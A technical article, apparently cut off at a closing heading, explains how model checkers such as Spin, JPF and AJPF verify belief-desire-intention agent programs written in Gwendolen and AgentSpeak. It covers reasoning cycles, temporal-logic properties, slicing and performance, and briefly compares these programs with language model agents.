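# Verifying belief-desire-intention agent programs, and what carries over to language model agents

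## What a BDI agent program is and how a model checker examines it

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that stores its information about the world, its goals and its current commitments as separate data, and chooses what to do by matching a list of written plans against them. Engineers have used such programs to make decisions in spacecraft, unmanned aircraft and robots, often in place of a human pilot or operator. Model checking automatically searches everything a system can do for violations of a stated requirement. From about 2003, researchers applied model checking to BDI agents, which let them prove statements about why an agent acts as well as what it does. In many newer software agents, a language model, which is a neural network that produces text, picks each action, and there is no list of plans to read. How much of the BDI work applies to these agents depends on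 exactly what the older proofs were about.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions

The vocabulary comes from Michael Bratman's *Intentions, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), a philosophy book about how people decide what to do. Bratman held that an intention is more than a strong desire. Someone who intends to catch the nine o'clock train has settled the matter and stops weighing alternatives unless something changes. *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (2020) traces the software side to the Procedural Reasoning System, which Georgeff and Lansky introduced in 1987, and to the many languages that built on it. Rao and Georgeff (1995) argued that a system working under practical limits needs beliefs, desires and intentions to act appropriately. They also described a practical interpreter and an air-traffic management system called OASIS, which was being tested at Sydney airport.

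The definitions have changed little since then. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) defines beliefs as the agent's information about itself, other agents and its environment. This information may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are the agent's long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing.

Three languages matter most for the verification work. In 1996 Rao published AgentSpeak, a logic-based language in which a program consists of beliefs and plans. Jason is a widely used implementation of AgentSpeak. Dennis and Farwer, in *Gwendolen*, presented the third language, Gwendolen, as a test case for a toolkit for letting one model checker handle many agent languages. They wrote that they did not intend it as an actual programming language, but it later became one. The 2020 work on adaptable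 reasoning used Gwendolen because its agents are verifiable, and *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) still gives it as the example of a language whose programs a checker can examine exhaustively.

### Plans and the reasoning cycle

A Gwendolen plan has a trigger, a guard and a body. Here is one, slightly tidied, from a robot that clears rubble off a grid of squares in Dennis (2024), in *The MCAPL Framework Manual 2024*:

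`+rubble(X,Y) : {~B at(2,2)} ← lift_rubble, +checked(X,Y)`

The trigger, before the colon, is the event of the agent coming to believe that there is rubble in square (X,Y). The guard, in braces, is a condition on the agent's data. Here, the agent must not believe it is at (2,2), the square where it drops what it has collected. The body lists the steps to carry out, which are to lift the rubble and then add the belief that the square is done. Capital letters are variables, which the interpreter fills in when it matches the plan to an actual event.

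The `~` in the guard means that the agent lacks a belief, which is different from believing that something is false. If a robot's position sensor has failed, leaving it with no belief about where it is, it satisfies this guard everywhere, including at (2,2).

Goals can also be triggers, and are written with an exclamation mark. A plan with the trigger `+!goto(Room)` and the guard `upstairs(Room)` might have a body that sets the goal of reaching the stairs and then sets the original goal again. Gwendolen has achievement goals, which last until the agent holds the matching belief, and perform goals, which end when the plan's steps are finished. When the interpreter adopts a plan, it puts the plan's steps on a stack. The intention is that stack together with the event that triggered the plan.

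A fixed loop called the reasoning cycle runs the agent program, and in Gwendolen it has six stages, A to F. Suppose the rubble robot has just moved to square (3,4) and there is rubble there.

- **Stage E.** Gwendolen asks the environment for the agent's current percepts, the items of information it can detect, and compares them with its beliefs. `rubble(3,4)` is new, so Gwendolen creates an intention to add that belief.
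- **Stage F.** It turns any messages from other agents into intentions as well.
- **Stage A.** The next pass begins, and Gwendolen selects one intention, rotating through those that are not waiting for something. If none is available, the agent sleeps until something changes.
- **Stage B.** It collects every plan that applies to the selected intention. An intention that already has steps on its stack simply continues.
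- **Stage C.** It takes the first plan on the list.
- **Stage D.** It executes the top step of the intention, and only that step.

So the robot needs at least three passes: one to add the belief (the event that triggers the plan), one to lift the rubble, and one to record the square as checked. If stage B finds no plan, Gwendolen deletes the intention, unless a goal triggered it. In that case, Gwendolen registers a problem with the goal and issues a warning.

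Because stage A rotates through the intentions, their steps mix, which easily causes bugs. In one version of the manual's robot example, the robot must switch on warning lights before it lifts anything and retreat to square (0,0) when an alarm sounds. In one run, it finds rubble at (0,2), switches on its lights, drives to (0,0) because of the alarm, and then performs the lift in the wrong square. Each plan is reasonable on its own. The program can prevent such mixing with a special step that locks an intention, so that Gwendolen executes nothing else until the program unlocks it.

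### States, runs and counterexamples

A state consists of every agent's beliefs, goals and intentions and the condition of the environment at one moment. A run is a sequence of states that starts from the initial state. It may go on forever, but the number of different states must be finite. A model checker covers every run, while a tester examines only some. Full coverage is possible because two runs that reach the same state have the same possible futures from there.

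BDI languages generally contain no randomness of their own, so a single agent in a fixed environment would have only one possible run, and one test would be enough to check it. Other runs become possible when a scheduler chooses which of several agents moves next, or when information arrives through percepts or messages. At each of these points, the model checker follows one option until the run ends or reaches a state it has already visited, then backs up and tries the next option.

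The requirements are written in temporal logic, where □p means that p holds now and at every later moment, and ◇p means that p holds now or at some later moment. "The aircraft never collides" is □¬collision, where ¬ means "not", and "Every request eventually gets a reply" is □(request → ◇reply). A finite part of a run is enough to refute the first requirement. To refute the second, the checker has to find a request that never gets a reply, which in a program that does not stop means finding a loop with no reply in it.

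A model checker usually tests a property by looking for a run on which its negation is true, and *Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) follows this method. The checker converts the negated property into a Büchi automaton, a small graph that accepts exactly the infinite runs on which the negation holds. It then moves through the program's states and the automaton in step. If it finds a path that the automaton accepts, that path is a counterexample, a concrete history in which the program violates the property. If the search ends without finding one, the property holds on every run.

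The manual includes an example in which one agent holds a block, a second holds a flag, and each puts down what it is holding. If the block goes down before the flag, the second agent picks the block up. The property to check is that the second agent eventually believes it is holding the block. The negation is that it never believes this, and the automaton for the negation has a single working state with an arrow back to itself, which a run can keep following as long as the belief is absent. The checker reported the path through states 0 to 6, on which the second agent puts the flag down first, performs an action with a random outcome and goes to sleep. The first agent then puts down the block, and the second wakes and goes back to sleep without touching it. This path shows that the property is false, and the programmer can replay the same sequence of choices outside the checker to see why.

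### Checking the program, or a model of it

In ordinary model checking, someone describes the system in the checker's input language. The checker examines only that description, so whether the result holds for the software depends on how faithful the description is. In program model checking, the checker instead executes the real program along every path. Dennis and colleagues explain that this requires a way to access all the program's executions. For Java, the tool Java PathFinder (JPF) does this with a modified virtual machine, the layer that runs Java programs. Program model checking avoids the risk of an inaccurate description, but the search is typically much slower.

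AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder) extends JPF to check BDI programs whose interpreter is written in Java. It checks the code that the agent will run in operation, but does so beforehand, so it doesn't slow the running agent, as *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* points out.

The outside world, such as a motorway, is not a Java program, so someone still has to write an environment model that supplies the agent's percepts. In the manual, Dennis recommends starting from the agent rather than trying to simulate the motorway. This means listing every percept and message that can affect the agent's program, then writing an environment that supplies a random selection of them each time the agent has acted. The checker treats the random choice as a branching point and tries every selection. Such a model is an over-approximation, meaning that it allows everything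 that might happen in the real world and much that never would. It still assumes that percepts change only after the agent has acted, which the manual describes as fairly safe when deliberation is much faster than action.

With so little assumed about the environment, even "if the car accelerates, it will eventually be at the speed limit" is false in the manual's motorway example, because nothing in a random environment connects pressing the accelerator with the car's speed. The property has to include that connection as an explicit assumption: supposing that whenever the car accelerates it eventually believes it has reached the limit, the agent goes on to do the right thing. Arguably the assumption belongs there, since anyone who reads the property can see it.

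### What the property language refers to

AJPF's property language adds five operators to temporal logic, which has no operator for belief on its own. The table shows what the checker looks up for each added operator when the agent is a Gwendolen program.

| Operator | Reading | What the checker looks up |
|---|---|---|
| B(ag, f) | agent ag believes f | the agent's stored beliefs, and what its reasoning rules derive |
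| G(ag, f) | ag has the goal f | the agent's stored goals |
| I(ag, f) | ag intends f | f is among the goals and the agent has selected a plan for it |
| A(ag, f) | ag did f | the last action that changed the environment was f, by ag |
| P(f) | f is perceptible | the percepts that currently hold in the environment |

The 2024 manual has a sixth, "intends to do", which is true when a given action is waiting on the stack of some intention. A property combines these with "or", "not" and the temporal operators. In a program with a lifting robot and a medic, □¬B(medic, bad) means that the medic never believes `bad`. The property □(A(lifter, move_to(5,5)) → P(human(5,5))) means that whenever the lifter's move to square (5,5) is the latest action, a human is perceptible there. This second property connects an action with the simulated world, whereas the first is about the contents of one agent's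 memory.

B(ag, f) is true when a lookup of f in ag's beliefs succeeds. The belief may be false, and the agent infers from it only what the programmer's rules allow, which need not include everything that logically follows. The f inside an operator must be a plain fact, so B(a, B(b, f)), "a believes that b believes f", is not a formula of the language. Dennis and colleagues left out such nested beliefs because agent languages do not typically implement a full logic of belief, and they describe their operators as shallow, much like special predicates. The truth of every such formula is therefore a fact about the program's memory and requires no interpretation.

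The operator A refers to the agent's most recent action. Once an agent has done f, A(ag, f) stays true until that agent acts again or another agent changes the environment. (The original Gwendolen kept a record of all past actions, purely to allow reasoning about what the agent had done.) The checker compares the property with the program only at certain points, by default once per reasoning cycle, so an action that the agent both plans and executes between two checks never shows up under "intends to do".

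### An obstacle and a clear path

The smallest useful example comes from Dennis, in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*. An agent steers a vehicle and has two rules: if you believe there is an obstacle, stop; if you believe there is a path, follow it. Other software has already boiled the sensor data down to two percepts, `obstacle` and `path`, each of which is either present or absent. Dennis gives the rules in English. As Gwendolen plans, with a goal `travel` as the trigger, they could look like this:

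`+!travel : {B obstacle} ← stop`

`+!travel : {B path} ← follow_path`

The requirement is that if the agent believes there is an obstacle, it will try to stop. In the property language that is □(B(ag, obstacle) → ◇A(ag, stop)). "Try" is the right word, since A records that the agent gave the command and implies nothing about the brakes. Two percepts make four combinations, hence four belief states from which the agent has to choose:

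| Beliefs | Plans that apply | Action, with the stop plan first | Action, with the path plan first |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | none | none | none |
| obstacle | stop | stop | stop |
| path | follow | follow | follow |
| obstacle and path | both | stop | **follow** |

With the stop plan first, the property holds in every row. Swapping the two plans changes only one of the four rows. In that row, stage C takes the first applicable plan, which is now `follow_path`, and the vehicle drives on towards the obstacle. The negated property is that at some point the agent believes there is an obstacle and from then on never stops. The run that begins with both percepts and continues with `follow_path` satisfies it, so the checker returns that run as the counterexample. According to Dennis, wrong priorities when several things happen at once are typical of the errors the method finds. They are also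 easy to miss in testing, because each rule works on its own.

The ◇ property may be too weak if the agent chooses repeatedly, with new percepts each time. It only requires the agent to stop eventually, so it holds in a run where the badly ordered agent drives on once and stops at the next decision. A stricter property, that the agent never believes there is an obstacle while its action is `follow_path`, fails even for the correct program. If an obstacle appears while the agent is following a clear path, its latest action is still `follow_path` until it reacts. Because A refers to the latest action, the checker would report an error where there is none.

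A person can check four cases by hand, but n percepts give 2ⁿ combinations at every decision, and these multiply with each further decision in the sequence. The checking therefore has to be automated, and even then it can take a long time.

### Language model agents

A language model agent also runs in a loop, but a model determines what it does, rather than a list of plans. The model takes text and produces more text, usually by sampling each next piece from a probability distribution. Ordinary code, called the harness, assembles the model's input from the user's instructions, a description of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. Tools are operations, such as searching the web, editing a file or running a command, that the model can request in an agreed format. The harness parses the model's output, executes the request, appends the result to the record and calls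 the model again, until the model produces a final answer or the harness reaches a limit. In terms of Gwendolen's cycle, the harness executes steps and fetches information, as stages D and E do, while the model makes the choice that stages B and C make by matching plans and taking the first. If such an agent controlled the vehicle, the same four combinations of percepts would be possible, but the order of two lines of code would no longer fix what the agent does in the fourth.

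## Litter-collecting robots: AgentSpeak programs translated for existing model checkers

The first team to model check BDI programs, which included Rafael Bordini, Michael Fisher, Willem Visser and Michael Wooldridge, translated AgentSpeak programs into the input languages of existing model checkers rather than writing a new one, because some of those checkers had already been developed for more than a decade. *Model Checking Multi-Agent Programs with CASP* (Bordini, Fisher and colleagues, 2003) describes the resulting tools. CASP (Checking AgentSpeak Programs) translates AgentSpeak source files either into Promela, the input language of the widely used checker Spin, or into Java, for the checker JPF.

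### Making AgentSpeak finite

Model checking needs a finite number of states, which AgentSpeak as Rao defined it doesn't guarantee. Its terms can nest, so a program can go from believing `seen(near(rock1))` to believing `seen(near(near(rock1)))`, and so on indefinitely. The team therefore defined a restricted version, AgentSpeak(F), in which every argument is a plain constant or a variable. With ten constants, a two-argument predicate then has at most a hundred instances.

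Spin needs further restrictions. Even with a finite number of beliefs, the list of pending events or the stack of an intention can keep growing, so the user has to set a maximum size for each of these data structures before the translation. Plan triggers also cannot use variables in certain ways. JPF does not need preset size limits, but its search will not finish if the structures grow too much.

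As with AJPF, the user has to write the environment model by hand, here in Promela or Java. The model specifies which facts hold, how actions change them, and what each agent perceives.

### Belief, desire and intention as lookups

CASP's property language has the operators Bel, Des and Int, which become lookups in the translated agent's data. AJPF's later operators B, G and I work in much the same way. Unlike a desire, an intention requires an applicable plan.

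Bordini and colleagues illustrate the language with an agent that books concert tickets. When someone announces a concert by an artist the agent likes, it adopts the goal `book_tickets`. Its plan for that goal starts by calling the venue, and the guard requires that the phone is not busy. While the phone is busy, the agent desires to book tickets but does not intend to. So one can reasonably require

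□((Int i book_tickets(a1,v1)) → ◇(Does i call(v1)))

which means that whenever agent i intends to book, it eventually calls. With Des in place of Int, the property would fail on any run where the phone stays busy.

Does is true when the agent has requested an action and that action is the next one the environment will carry out, whereas AJPF's A refers to the most recent action. Does is more convenient for a rule such as "never do this without believing that", because it is true just before the action. A fact written without any operator refers to the environment, whatever the agents believe about it.

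CASP replaces these operators with checks on data, leaving an ordinary temporal formula that Spin and JPF can handle.

### Two robots and their litter

The team's best-known example has two robots, supposedly on Mars, on a grid of 5 by 5 squares with two pieces of litter in random places. Robot r1 searches the squares one by one, picks up any litter it finds and carries it to robot r2, which burns it. Dennis and colleagues later translated the AgentSpeak code directly into Gwendolen. In that version, slightly tidied, r1's main plans are:

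`+pos(r1,X,Y) : {B checking(slots), ~B garbage(r1)} ← next(slot)`

`+garbage(r1) : {B checking(slots)} ← +!stop(check), +!take(garb,r2), +!continue(check)`

`+!continue(check) : {True} ← +!go(back), -pos(back,X,Y), +checking(slots), next(slot)`

Robot r2 has a single plan:

`+garbage(r2) : {True} ← burn(garb)`

The first plan moves r1 to the next square whenever it arrives in a square with no litter. When there is litter, the second plan sets the goals `stop`, `take` and `continue`, in that order. The plan for `stop` stores the current square under the name `back` and deletes the belief `checking(slots)`. The plan for `take` repeats the action `pick` until r1 no longer believes there is litter in its square, because a grab can fail. r1 then drives to r2 and drops the litter. The plan for `continue` brings r1 back to the stored square and restarts the search.

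While r1 carries litter to r2, it must not hold the belief `checking(slots)`. Every step changes r1's position, which triggers the first plan. If r1 still held the belief, that plan would send it to the next square of its search with the litter on board. The belief's absence also keeps r1 from picking up the piece it has just dropped beside r2.

One of the properties the team checked involves this belief:

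◇((Int r1 continue(check)) ∧ (Bel r1 checking(slots)))

The formula means that r1 at some point intends to continue its check while believing that it is checking squares. At the start r1 has the belief but not the intention. The `stop` plan removes the belief before `continue` begins, and `continue` restores it just before its last step. The two conditions therefore hold together only at the very end of a delivery, so proving the property shows that on every run r1 finds litter, takes it to r2, returns and resumes its check. The result is still modest, because the formula would also be true if r2 never burned anything or if the second piece of litter stayed where it was.

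### 65 seconds and 18 hours

Dennis and colleagues report that, in the original experiments, Spin took 65 seconds to check this property and visited 333,413 states. JPF took 18 hours, but visited only 236,946 states. Spin therefore visited about 5,100 states a second, and JPF fewer than four.

JPF's slowness is easier to explain than its state count. Dennis and colleagues found the same slowness in AJPF, which also runs on JPF, and traced it to the many low-level Java instructions that JPF's virtual machine has to process for each transition between states. Spin works on a model written for model checking, which requires far less low-level processing.

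That probably accounts for the smaller number of states as well. The two tools were searching different implementations of the same agents, one in Promela and one in Java. The number of states depends on how finely a program's execution is divided into transitions. If a long stretch of Java runs as one transition, it produces no intermediate states, whereas the same work in Promela may pass through several states that Spin has to store. When Dennis and colleagues repeated the check in AJPF, the count fell by another factor of ten, but the run still took hours. State counts from different tools are therefore a poor guide to which check is faster.

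In 2003 the team already knew that JPF scaled worse than Spin, but they found Java a much more suitable target. The translated agents were clearer and easier to extend, and most practical agent systems used Java.

### Deleting plans that cannot affect the answer

Two robots with ten plans between them are a small system, but the number of states grows exponentially as agents are added. One remedy is to check a smaller program that is certain to give the same answer. Programmers had long used slicing for debugging, stripping a program down to the parts that affect a chosen variable. In *State-Space Reduction Techniques in Agent Verification*, Bordini, Fisher and colleagues adapted slicing to AgentSpeak, keeping the parts that affect the property being checked.

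Their algorithm first draws a graph of what can influence what. Arrows lead from a plan's trigger to its steps, from a step that sets a goal to the plans for that goal, from an action to the percepts it changes, and from those percepts to the plans they trigger. The algorithm then takes each part of the property in turn and marks every plan from whose trigger a path leads to something relevant:

| Part of the property | What a plan must be able to reach for the algorithm to keep it |
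|---|---|
| Bel ag b | a point where b enters or leaves ag's beliefs, or changes in the environment |
| Des ag g | a step in one of ag's plans that sets the goal g |
| Int ag g | the trigger of one of ag's plans for g |
| Does ag a | a step in one of ag's plans that performs a |

The algorithm deletes all unmarked plans, then any agent left with no plans. In one of the paper's examples, the property is about whether an agent desires g2, and the slice omits the agent's only plan for achieving g2. The omission is correct because, by the definition of desire, an agent can desire something it has no plan for.

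The test case was an AgentSpeak program of 25 plans for a Mars rover. Its model was Sojourner, which on its 22nd Martian day failed to position itself properly against a rock. The spectrometer, the instrument for analysing the rock, collected no useful data, and the rover could not go back. The first property checked is aimed at this kind of failure:

□((Does amr place_spectrometer(R)) → (Bel amr correctly_positioned(R)))

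One property is that whenever the rover (amr) places its spectrometer on rock R, it believes it is in the right position. A rover that was wrong about its position would satisfy this property and still miss the rock. *Model Checking Rational Agents* (Bordini, Fisher and colleagues, 2004) proposed verifying lower-level software, such as the image processing that looks for a safe path, separately and by conventional methods. The check on the agent assumes that software's results are correct.

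For this property, the slice left out the plans for sending data to Earth, since the rover only uses them after it has used the spectrometer. That cut Spin's running time by 25.6% and its memory use by a third. A second property was that whenever the rover intends to transmit its remaining data, it eventually has no unsent data. Here the algorithm removed only one plan, for reacting to ordinary rocks that come into view, but this saved 26% of the time and 21% of the memory. Removing one plan can save that much because each new rock would otherwise start another intention, whose steps could mix with those of the transmission in many different orders. Spin's own slicing algorithm did not reduce the state space.

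Bordini, Fisher and colleagues (2009) gave the full version in *Property-based slicing for agent verification* and proved that the slice is "stuttering-equivalent" to the original program, meaning that both go through the same sequence of situations as far as the property is concerned, though one may stay in a situation for more steps than the other. A formula about the next state could distinguish them, but the property language has no "next" operator. Winikoff, Dennis and Fisher report in *Slicing Agent Programs for more Efficient Verification* that the earlier team's slicing, done entirely by hand, cut running time by 61% for one property.

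Winikoff and colleagues also tried the old method on Gwendolen programs, where it deleted too much. One program, a cruise control, had nine plans, several of which only make the car wait, for example until the road is safe. The old method removed these plans because they do nothing that is mentioned in the property being verified. But the waiting plans are needed, because a Gwendolen agent that has a goal and no applicable plan for it enters a tight loop and stops checking its percepts. The old method also removed the rule that ends the pursuit of a goal once the agent has achieved it. Which plans can safely be removed therefore depends on what the language does when no plan applies. Winikoff and colleagues suggest that the earlier team may never have come across Gwendolen's behaviour, which is unusual among BDI languages.

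Their own method keeps such plans but can cut single steps out of them. On the cruise control, both methods reduced the checking time from 12.4 seconds to a little over 5, so the new method's caution added almost no time. Both kept 24 of the 35 plans in a satellite program. The old method saved no time there, while the new one cut the check from about 38 minutes to 27 and the number of states from 117,554 to 67,670. They had not yet completed a formal proof that the new method is correct. The savings are useful but small compared with the growth of the state space, which multiplies with every extra agent.

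### Why the translations stopped, and where Jason stands

CASP worked only for AgentSpeak. Supporting another of the many BDI languages already in use would have meant working out again how to represent its beliefs, goals and intentions in Promela or Java. Dennis and colleagues, who included two of CASP's developers, called this work tedious and error-prone, and the resulting models very difficult to understand.

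That last complaint affects how far one can trust the proofs. In 2004 Bordini and colleagues said an advantage of their approach was that it checked the implemented program, without the usual gap between design and code. This is true of the agent's plans, but the interpreter that runs those plans was represented by a version of its behaviour written in Promela or purpose-built Java. If that version selected intentions in a different order from the robot's interpreter, the proof could be correct and the robot could still misbehave. Such a difference is hard to spot in a translation that few people can read. The successor project therefore moved the effort into a shared Java library for building interpreters, so that the checker could run the interpreter itself.

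This work did not produce a model checker for Jason, the commonly used implementation of AgentSpeak. Jason programs can contain nested terms and plans for handling failure, both of which CASP's developers listed in 2003 as features still to be added. When Dennis and colleagues published the new framework in 2012, its AgentSpeak interpreter was still in development, so they had to rewrite the litter robots in Gwendolen. An existing interpreter can also connect directly to AJPF, but without the shared library's optimisations. Checking a Jason program this way would be slower, but the proof would apply to the interpreter that runs the program.

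## The MCAPL framework: one model checker for many agent languages

The Model Checking Agent Programming Languages (MCAPL) project followed CASP and started in 2006 at the universities of Durham and Liverpool. The framework that Dennis and colleagues published in 2012 has two layers. The Agent Infrastructure Layer (AIL) is a library of Java classes that programmers use to build an interpreter for a BDI language. AJPF, the second layer, runs that interpreter inside JPF with the agent program loaded, and checks properties of the agents' beliefs, goals and actions.

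### Building an interpreter out of rules

AIL supplies the data structures that most BDI languages need, such as a store of beliefs, a plan library, a set of intentions and boxes for messages. The most elaborate is the intention, which AIL represents as a table. This one belongs to a robot that has started to clean a room:

| Event | Step | Guard | Variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| `+!clean()` | `+!goto(Room)` | `dirty(Room)` | Room = room1 |
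| `+!clean()` | `+!vacuum(Room)` | none | Room = room1 |

AIL works through the rows from the top. Once the robot has committed to reaching room1, a new row appears above the others, with `+!goto(Room)` as its event and a marker for "no plan yet" as its step. The rows of a plan for getting to the room then replace that row. AIL keeps no separate list of goals, so when a property refers to a goal, AJPF looks for it among the events in these tables.

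The reasoning cycle is a series of stages, each with one or more rules. A rule has a test for whether it applies and a change to make to the agent's data. The rule for adding a belief b applies when the top step of the current intention is to add b. It puts b in the belief store and removes the step. AIL comes with about forty rules, some of which are alternatives. For example, one rule for failed actions ignores the failure, and another records a problem with the goal so that the agent can react. The interpreter's developer chooses between them and can also replace defaults, such as taking the first applicable plan.

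Dennis and colleagues demonstrate the method on GOAL, a BDI language whose programs consist of conditional actions. Each conditional action tells the agent to use a certain capability if a condition on its beliefs and goals holds. A capability is an action together with the changes it makes to the agent's beliefs. AIL has neither construct, so the team represented a conditional action as a plan with no trigger, and a capability as a perform goal whose plan carries out the action and then updates the beliefs.

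That created a problem for the property language. GOAL's own goals are all achievement goals, but the intentions now also contained perform goals that stood for capabilities, so a property about an agent's goals would also have counted every capability it was using. The team therefore changed the lookup to return only achievement goals.

The rest of the work was mostly adding a few new rules to existing ones. The GOAL interpreter took about two weeks, and the interpreter for SAAPL (Simple Abstract Agent Programming Language) took about one week. The team also verified a system in which Gwendolen, GOAL and SAAPL agents worked together. AJPF can mix languages because it only requires that each agent can run one reasoning cycle at a time and provide a way to look up its beliefs, goals and so on.

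### The checking loop

AJPF first builds the Büchi automaton that accepts violations of the property. JPF had dropped its support for temporal logic when it became open source, so the team had to write this part themselves. The search then goes as follows:

1. JPF chooses which agent moves next, and that agent runs one complete reasoning cycle.
2. AJPF looks up the beliefs, goals, intentions, actions and percepts that the property mentions.
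3. It uses the answers to advance the automaton, keeping every automaton state that is compatible with the run so far.
4. If no automaton state is left, nothing that happens later on this run can violate the property, and JPF abandons the run. If the run has entered a loop of accepting states, it is a counterexample, and AJPF reports it.
5. Otherwise, the run continues. When it ends or reaches a state that JPF has already visited, JPF goes back to the most recent choice with an untried option and takes that option.

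The automaton runs in JPF's virtual machine alongside the agents, so its position is part of the state that JPF stores. This is necessary because two runs can bring the agents to the same situation when only one run still has an unanswered request.

JPF also explores schedules in which one agent runs forever and the others never get a turn. Almost every "eventually" property fails on such a run because of the schedule, not the agents' plans. AIL therefore has a rule that puts an agent to sleep when all its intentions are finished or suspended. The team also added a "wait for" step to the plan language, so that an agent waiting for a reply sleeps instead of repeating its reasoning cycle.

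### Keeping the number of states down

JPF was designed for Java programs in general, and would normally consider switching between agents at many points inside a reasoning cycle. AJPF prevents this by marking stretches of code as atomic, so that JPF executes them without considering alternatives. One such stretch initialises the agents at the start, which JPF would otherwise do many times in different orders. Bordini, Dennis and colleagues report in *Automated Verification of Multi-Agent Programs* that making this stretch atomic typically cuts checking time by 30% to 40%.

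Atomic sections within the reasoning cycle save far more. Bordini and colleagues checked that a single agent eventually picks up an object. Plain JPF took 7 minutes and visited 11,080 states, while AJPF took 4 seconds and visited 11. Even with one agent, the program has two threads (parts of a program that can run in any interleaving), one for the agent and one for the environment. Most of the extra states in plain JPF came from interleavings that made no difference to the agent.

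AJPF also has to recognise when two states are the same. If the interpreter counts its reasoning cycles, for example, the counter makes every state look new and the search never detects a loop. Programmers can mark such variables so that JPF ignores them when it compares states. But if a marked variable does affect the agent's behaviour, JPF may treat two different states as the same and skip everything that follows from the second.

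Finally, AJPF reduces the search by testing the property only at the end of a reasoning cycle, not after every rule. Each test can make the search branch, because the automaton may have several possible next states. With less frequent tests, AJPF misses anything that becomes true and then false again within a cycle, and Bordini and colleagues warn users not to write properties that depend on such changes.

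Suppose a language executed a whole plan in one cycle, and a plan opened a valve and closed it again. AJPF would then wrongly confirm that the valve is never open, and wrongly report a violation of the property that it is eventually open. The risk is smaller in Gwendolen because it executes only one step per cycle. But each interpreter's developer decides where the checkpoints fall, so anyone relying on a proof needs to know where they are.

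### Contract nets and auctions

Dennis and colleagues tested how AJPF handles more agents using two standard forms of cooperation, a contract net and an auction. In a contract net, a manager looks for another agent to do a task it cannot do itself. In their simplified version, the manager asks the agents one at a time, an agent volunteers if and only if it can do the task, and the manager accepts the first offer. The researchers checked whether the manager eventually believes all its goals are achieved. In the auction, several agents send bids to an auctioneer, and the researchers checked whether the highest bidder eventually believes it has won.

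Both properties held, but the number of states grew exponentially with the number of agents, and the largest contract net had only six agents. Other versions of the auction let agents form coalitions. If three agents bid 100, 150 and 200, the first two can pool their money and win with 250. In the most complicated version, an agent whose coalition loses stops trusting its partner and looks for another.

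In the published code for the basic four-agent version of the auction, the auctioneer never compares the bids. It waits until all three have arrived and then tells whichever agent bid 200 that it has won. The proof therefore shows that, for these particular bids, the messages arrive and have the right effect whatever their order, but not that the auctioneer can find the highest of any three bids.

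The team also checked six properties of one contract net, in which three agents bid for a single task g:

| Property | In words | States |
|---|---|---|
| ◇(G(ag2, g) ∨ G(ag3, g)) | agent 2 or agent 3 eventually has the goal g | 79 |
| ◇(I(ag2, g) ∨ I(ag3, g)) | agent 2 or agent 3 eventually intends g | 79 |
| ◇P(g) | g eventually becomes perceptible | 106 |
| ◇B(ag1, g) | agent 1 eventually believes g | 152 |
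| □(G(ag2, g) → ◇A(ag2, g)) | whenever agent 2 has the goal g, it eventually does g | 281 |
| □(G(ag3, respond(g, ag1)) → ◇(B(ag2, award(g)) ∨ A(ag3, a))) | whenever agent 3 has the goal of responding to agent 1, eventually agent 2 believes it has been awarded the task or agent 3 does the action a | 294 |

Dennis and colleagues conclude that the number of states depends mainly on the temporal operators and that the belief and goal operators add none, because the automaton treats them as simple true-or-false statements. The checking loop probably explains the order of the first four rows. AJPF stops exploring a run as soon as an "eventually" property has come true on it. An agent adopts the goal before g becomes perceptible, and g becomes perceptible before agent 1 can believe it. With the last two properties, AJPF can never stop early, because the agent might adopt the goal again later.

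### Why few states still take hours

Checking the litter robots took 9 hours for 23,655 states, or about 1.4 seconds per state. In AJPF, one transition between states can be a whole reasoning cycle, in which the interpreter compares plans with events, fills in variables and updates tables. The interpreter is a Java program running on JPF's virtual machine, which is also a Java program and runs on an ordinary virtual machine.

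In the single-agent experiment, AJPF executed about 1.05 million low-level Java instructions for 11 states, or roughly 96,000 per state, including start-up. Plain JPF executed about 21,000 per state. AJPF therefore needed a thousand times fewer states than plain JPF, but only about 220 times fewer instructions.

Dennis and colleagues argue that supporting many languages is not what makes AJPF slow, since CASP's translation into Java took 18 hours for the same property. They admit that the comparison is difficult because JPF had changed in the meantime. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) calls AJPF particularly slow, citing its 9 hours against Spin's 65 seconds, and also criticizes it for searching the whole state space again for every property. That is a drawback for anyone with many requirements to check. However, the timings are more than a decade old, and JPF was already much faster by the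 time Dennis and colleagues published them.

They considered two remedies. The first was to let the ordinary virtual machine execute parts of the interpreter that don't affect backtracking, such as variable matching, but their initial attempts were inconclusive. The second was to replace JPF with a faster model checker such as Spin. Later work pursued this idea by exporting the agent's states to other checkers.

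### Whether the interpreter matches the language

AJPF's proofs apply to an agent program as the AIL interpreter runs it. They carry over to GOAL as its designers defined it only if the interpreter follows that definition, which Dennis and colleagues say they have not proved. Verifying the Java code would have been a large project. They had also implemented a variant of GOAL, with capabilities represented as perform goals, so someone would first have to show that the variant is equivalent to the original. They thought such a proof would not take "an insurmountable amount of work".

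The original, more ambitious plan, according to MCAPL's project page, was to provide "automatic (and provably correct) translations" from existing agent languages. The team built prototypes of AIL and AgentSpeak in Maude, a tool for working with formal definitions of languages, and Bordini and colleagues hoped these would help prove the translations correct. The 2012 account contains no such proof.

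How much this matters depends on which interpreter runs the agent in operation. A Gwendolen agent can run on the same AIL interpreter that AJPF checked. If a bug in that interpreter makes the agent violate the property, AJPF will find the violation, whether or not the interpreter matches the published definition. It matters more for GOAL, which also has an implementation outside AIL. GOAL's definition does not specify which conditional action an agent should choose when several apply, so two interpreters can both follow it and still choose differently. In the example of the vehicle with an obstacle and a clear path, such a difference decided whether the vehicle stopped. A property proved with one interpreter may therefore fail with the other, even if both interpreters are proved correct.

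The same caution applies to the property language. AIL has default meanings for "believes" and "has the goal", and anyone writing an interpreter has to check that these fit the agent language or replace them. AJPF can also connect to agent platforms that have no formal definition, as long as they run in Java. In that case, whoever connects the platform has to decide what counts as a belief, and the proof depends on that decision.

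### Would testing be enough?

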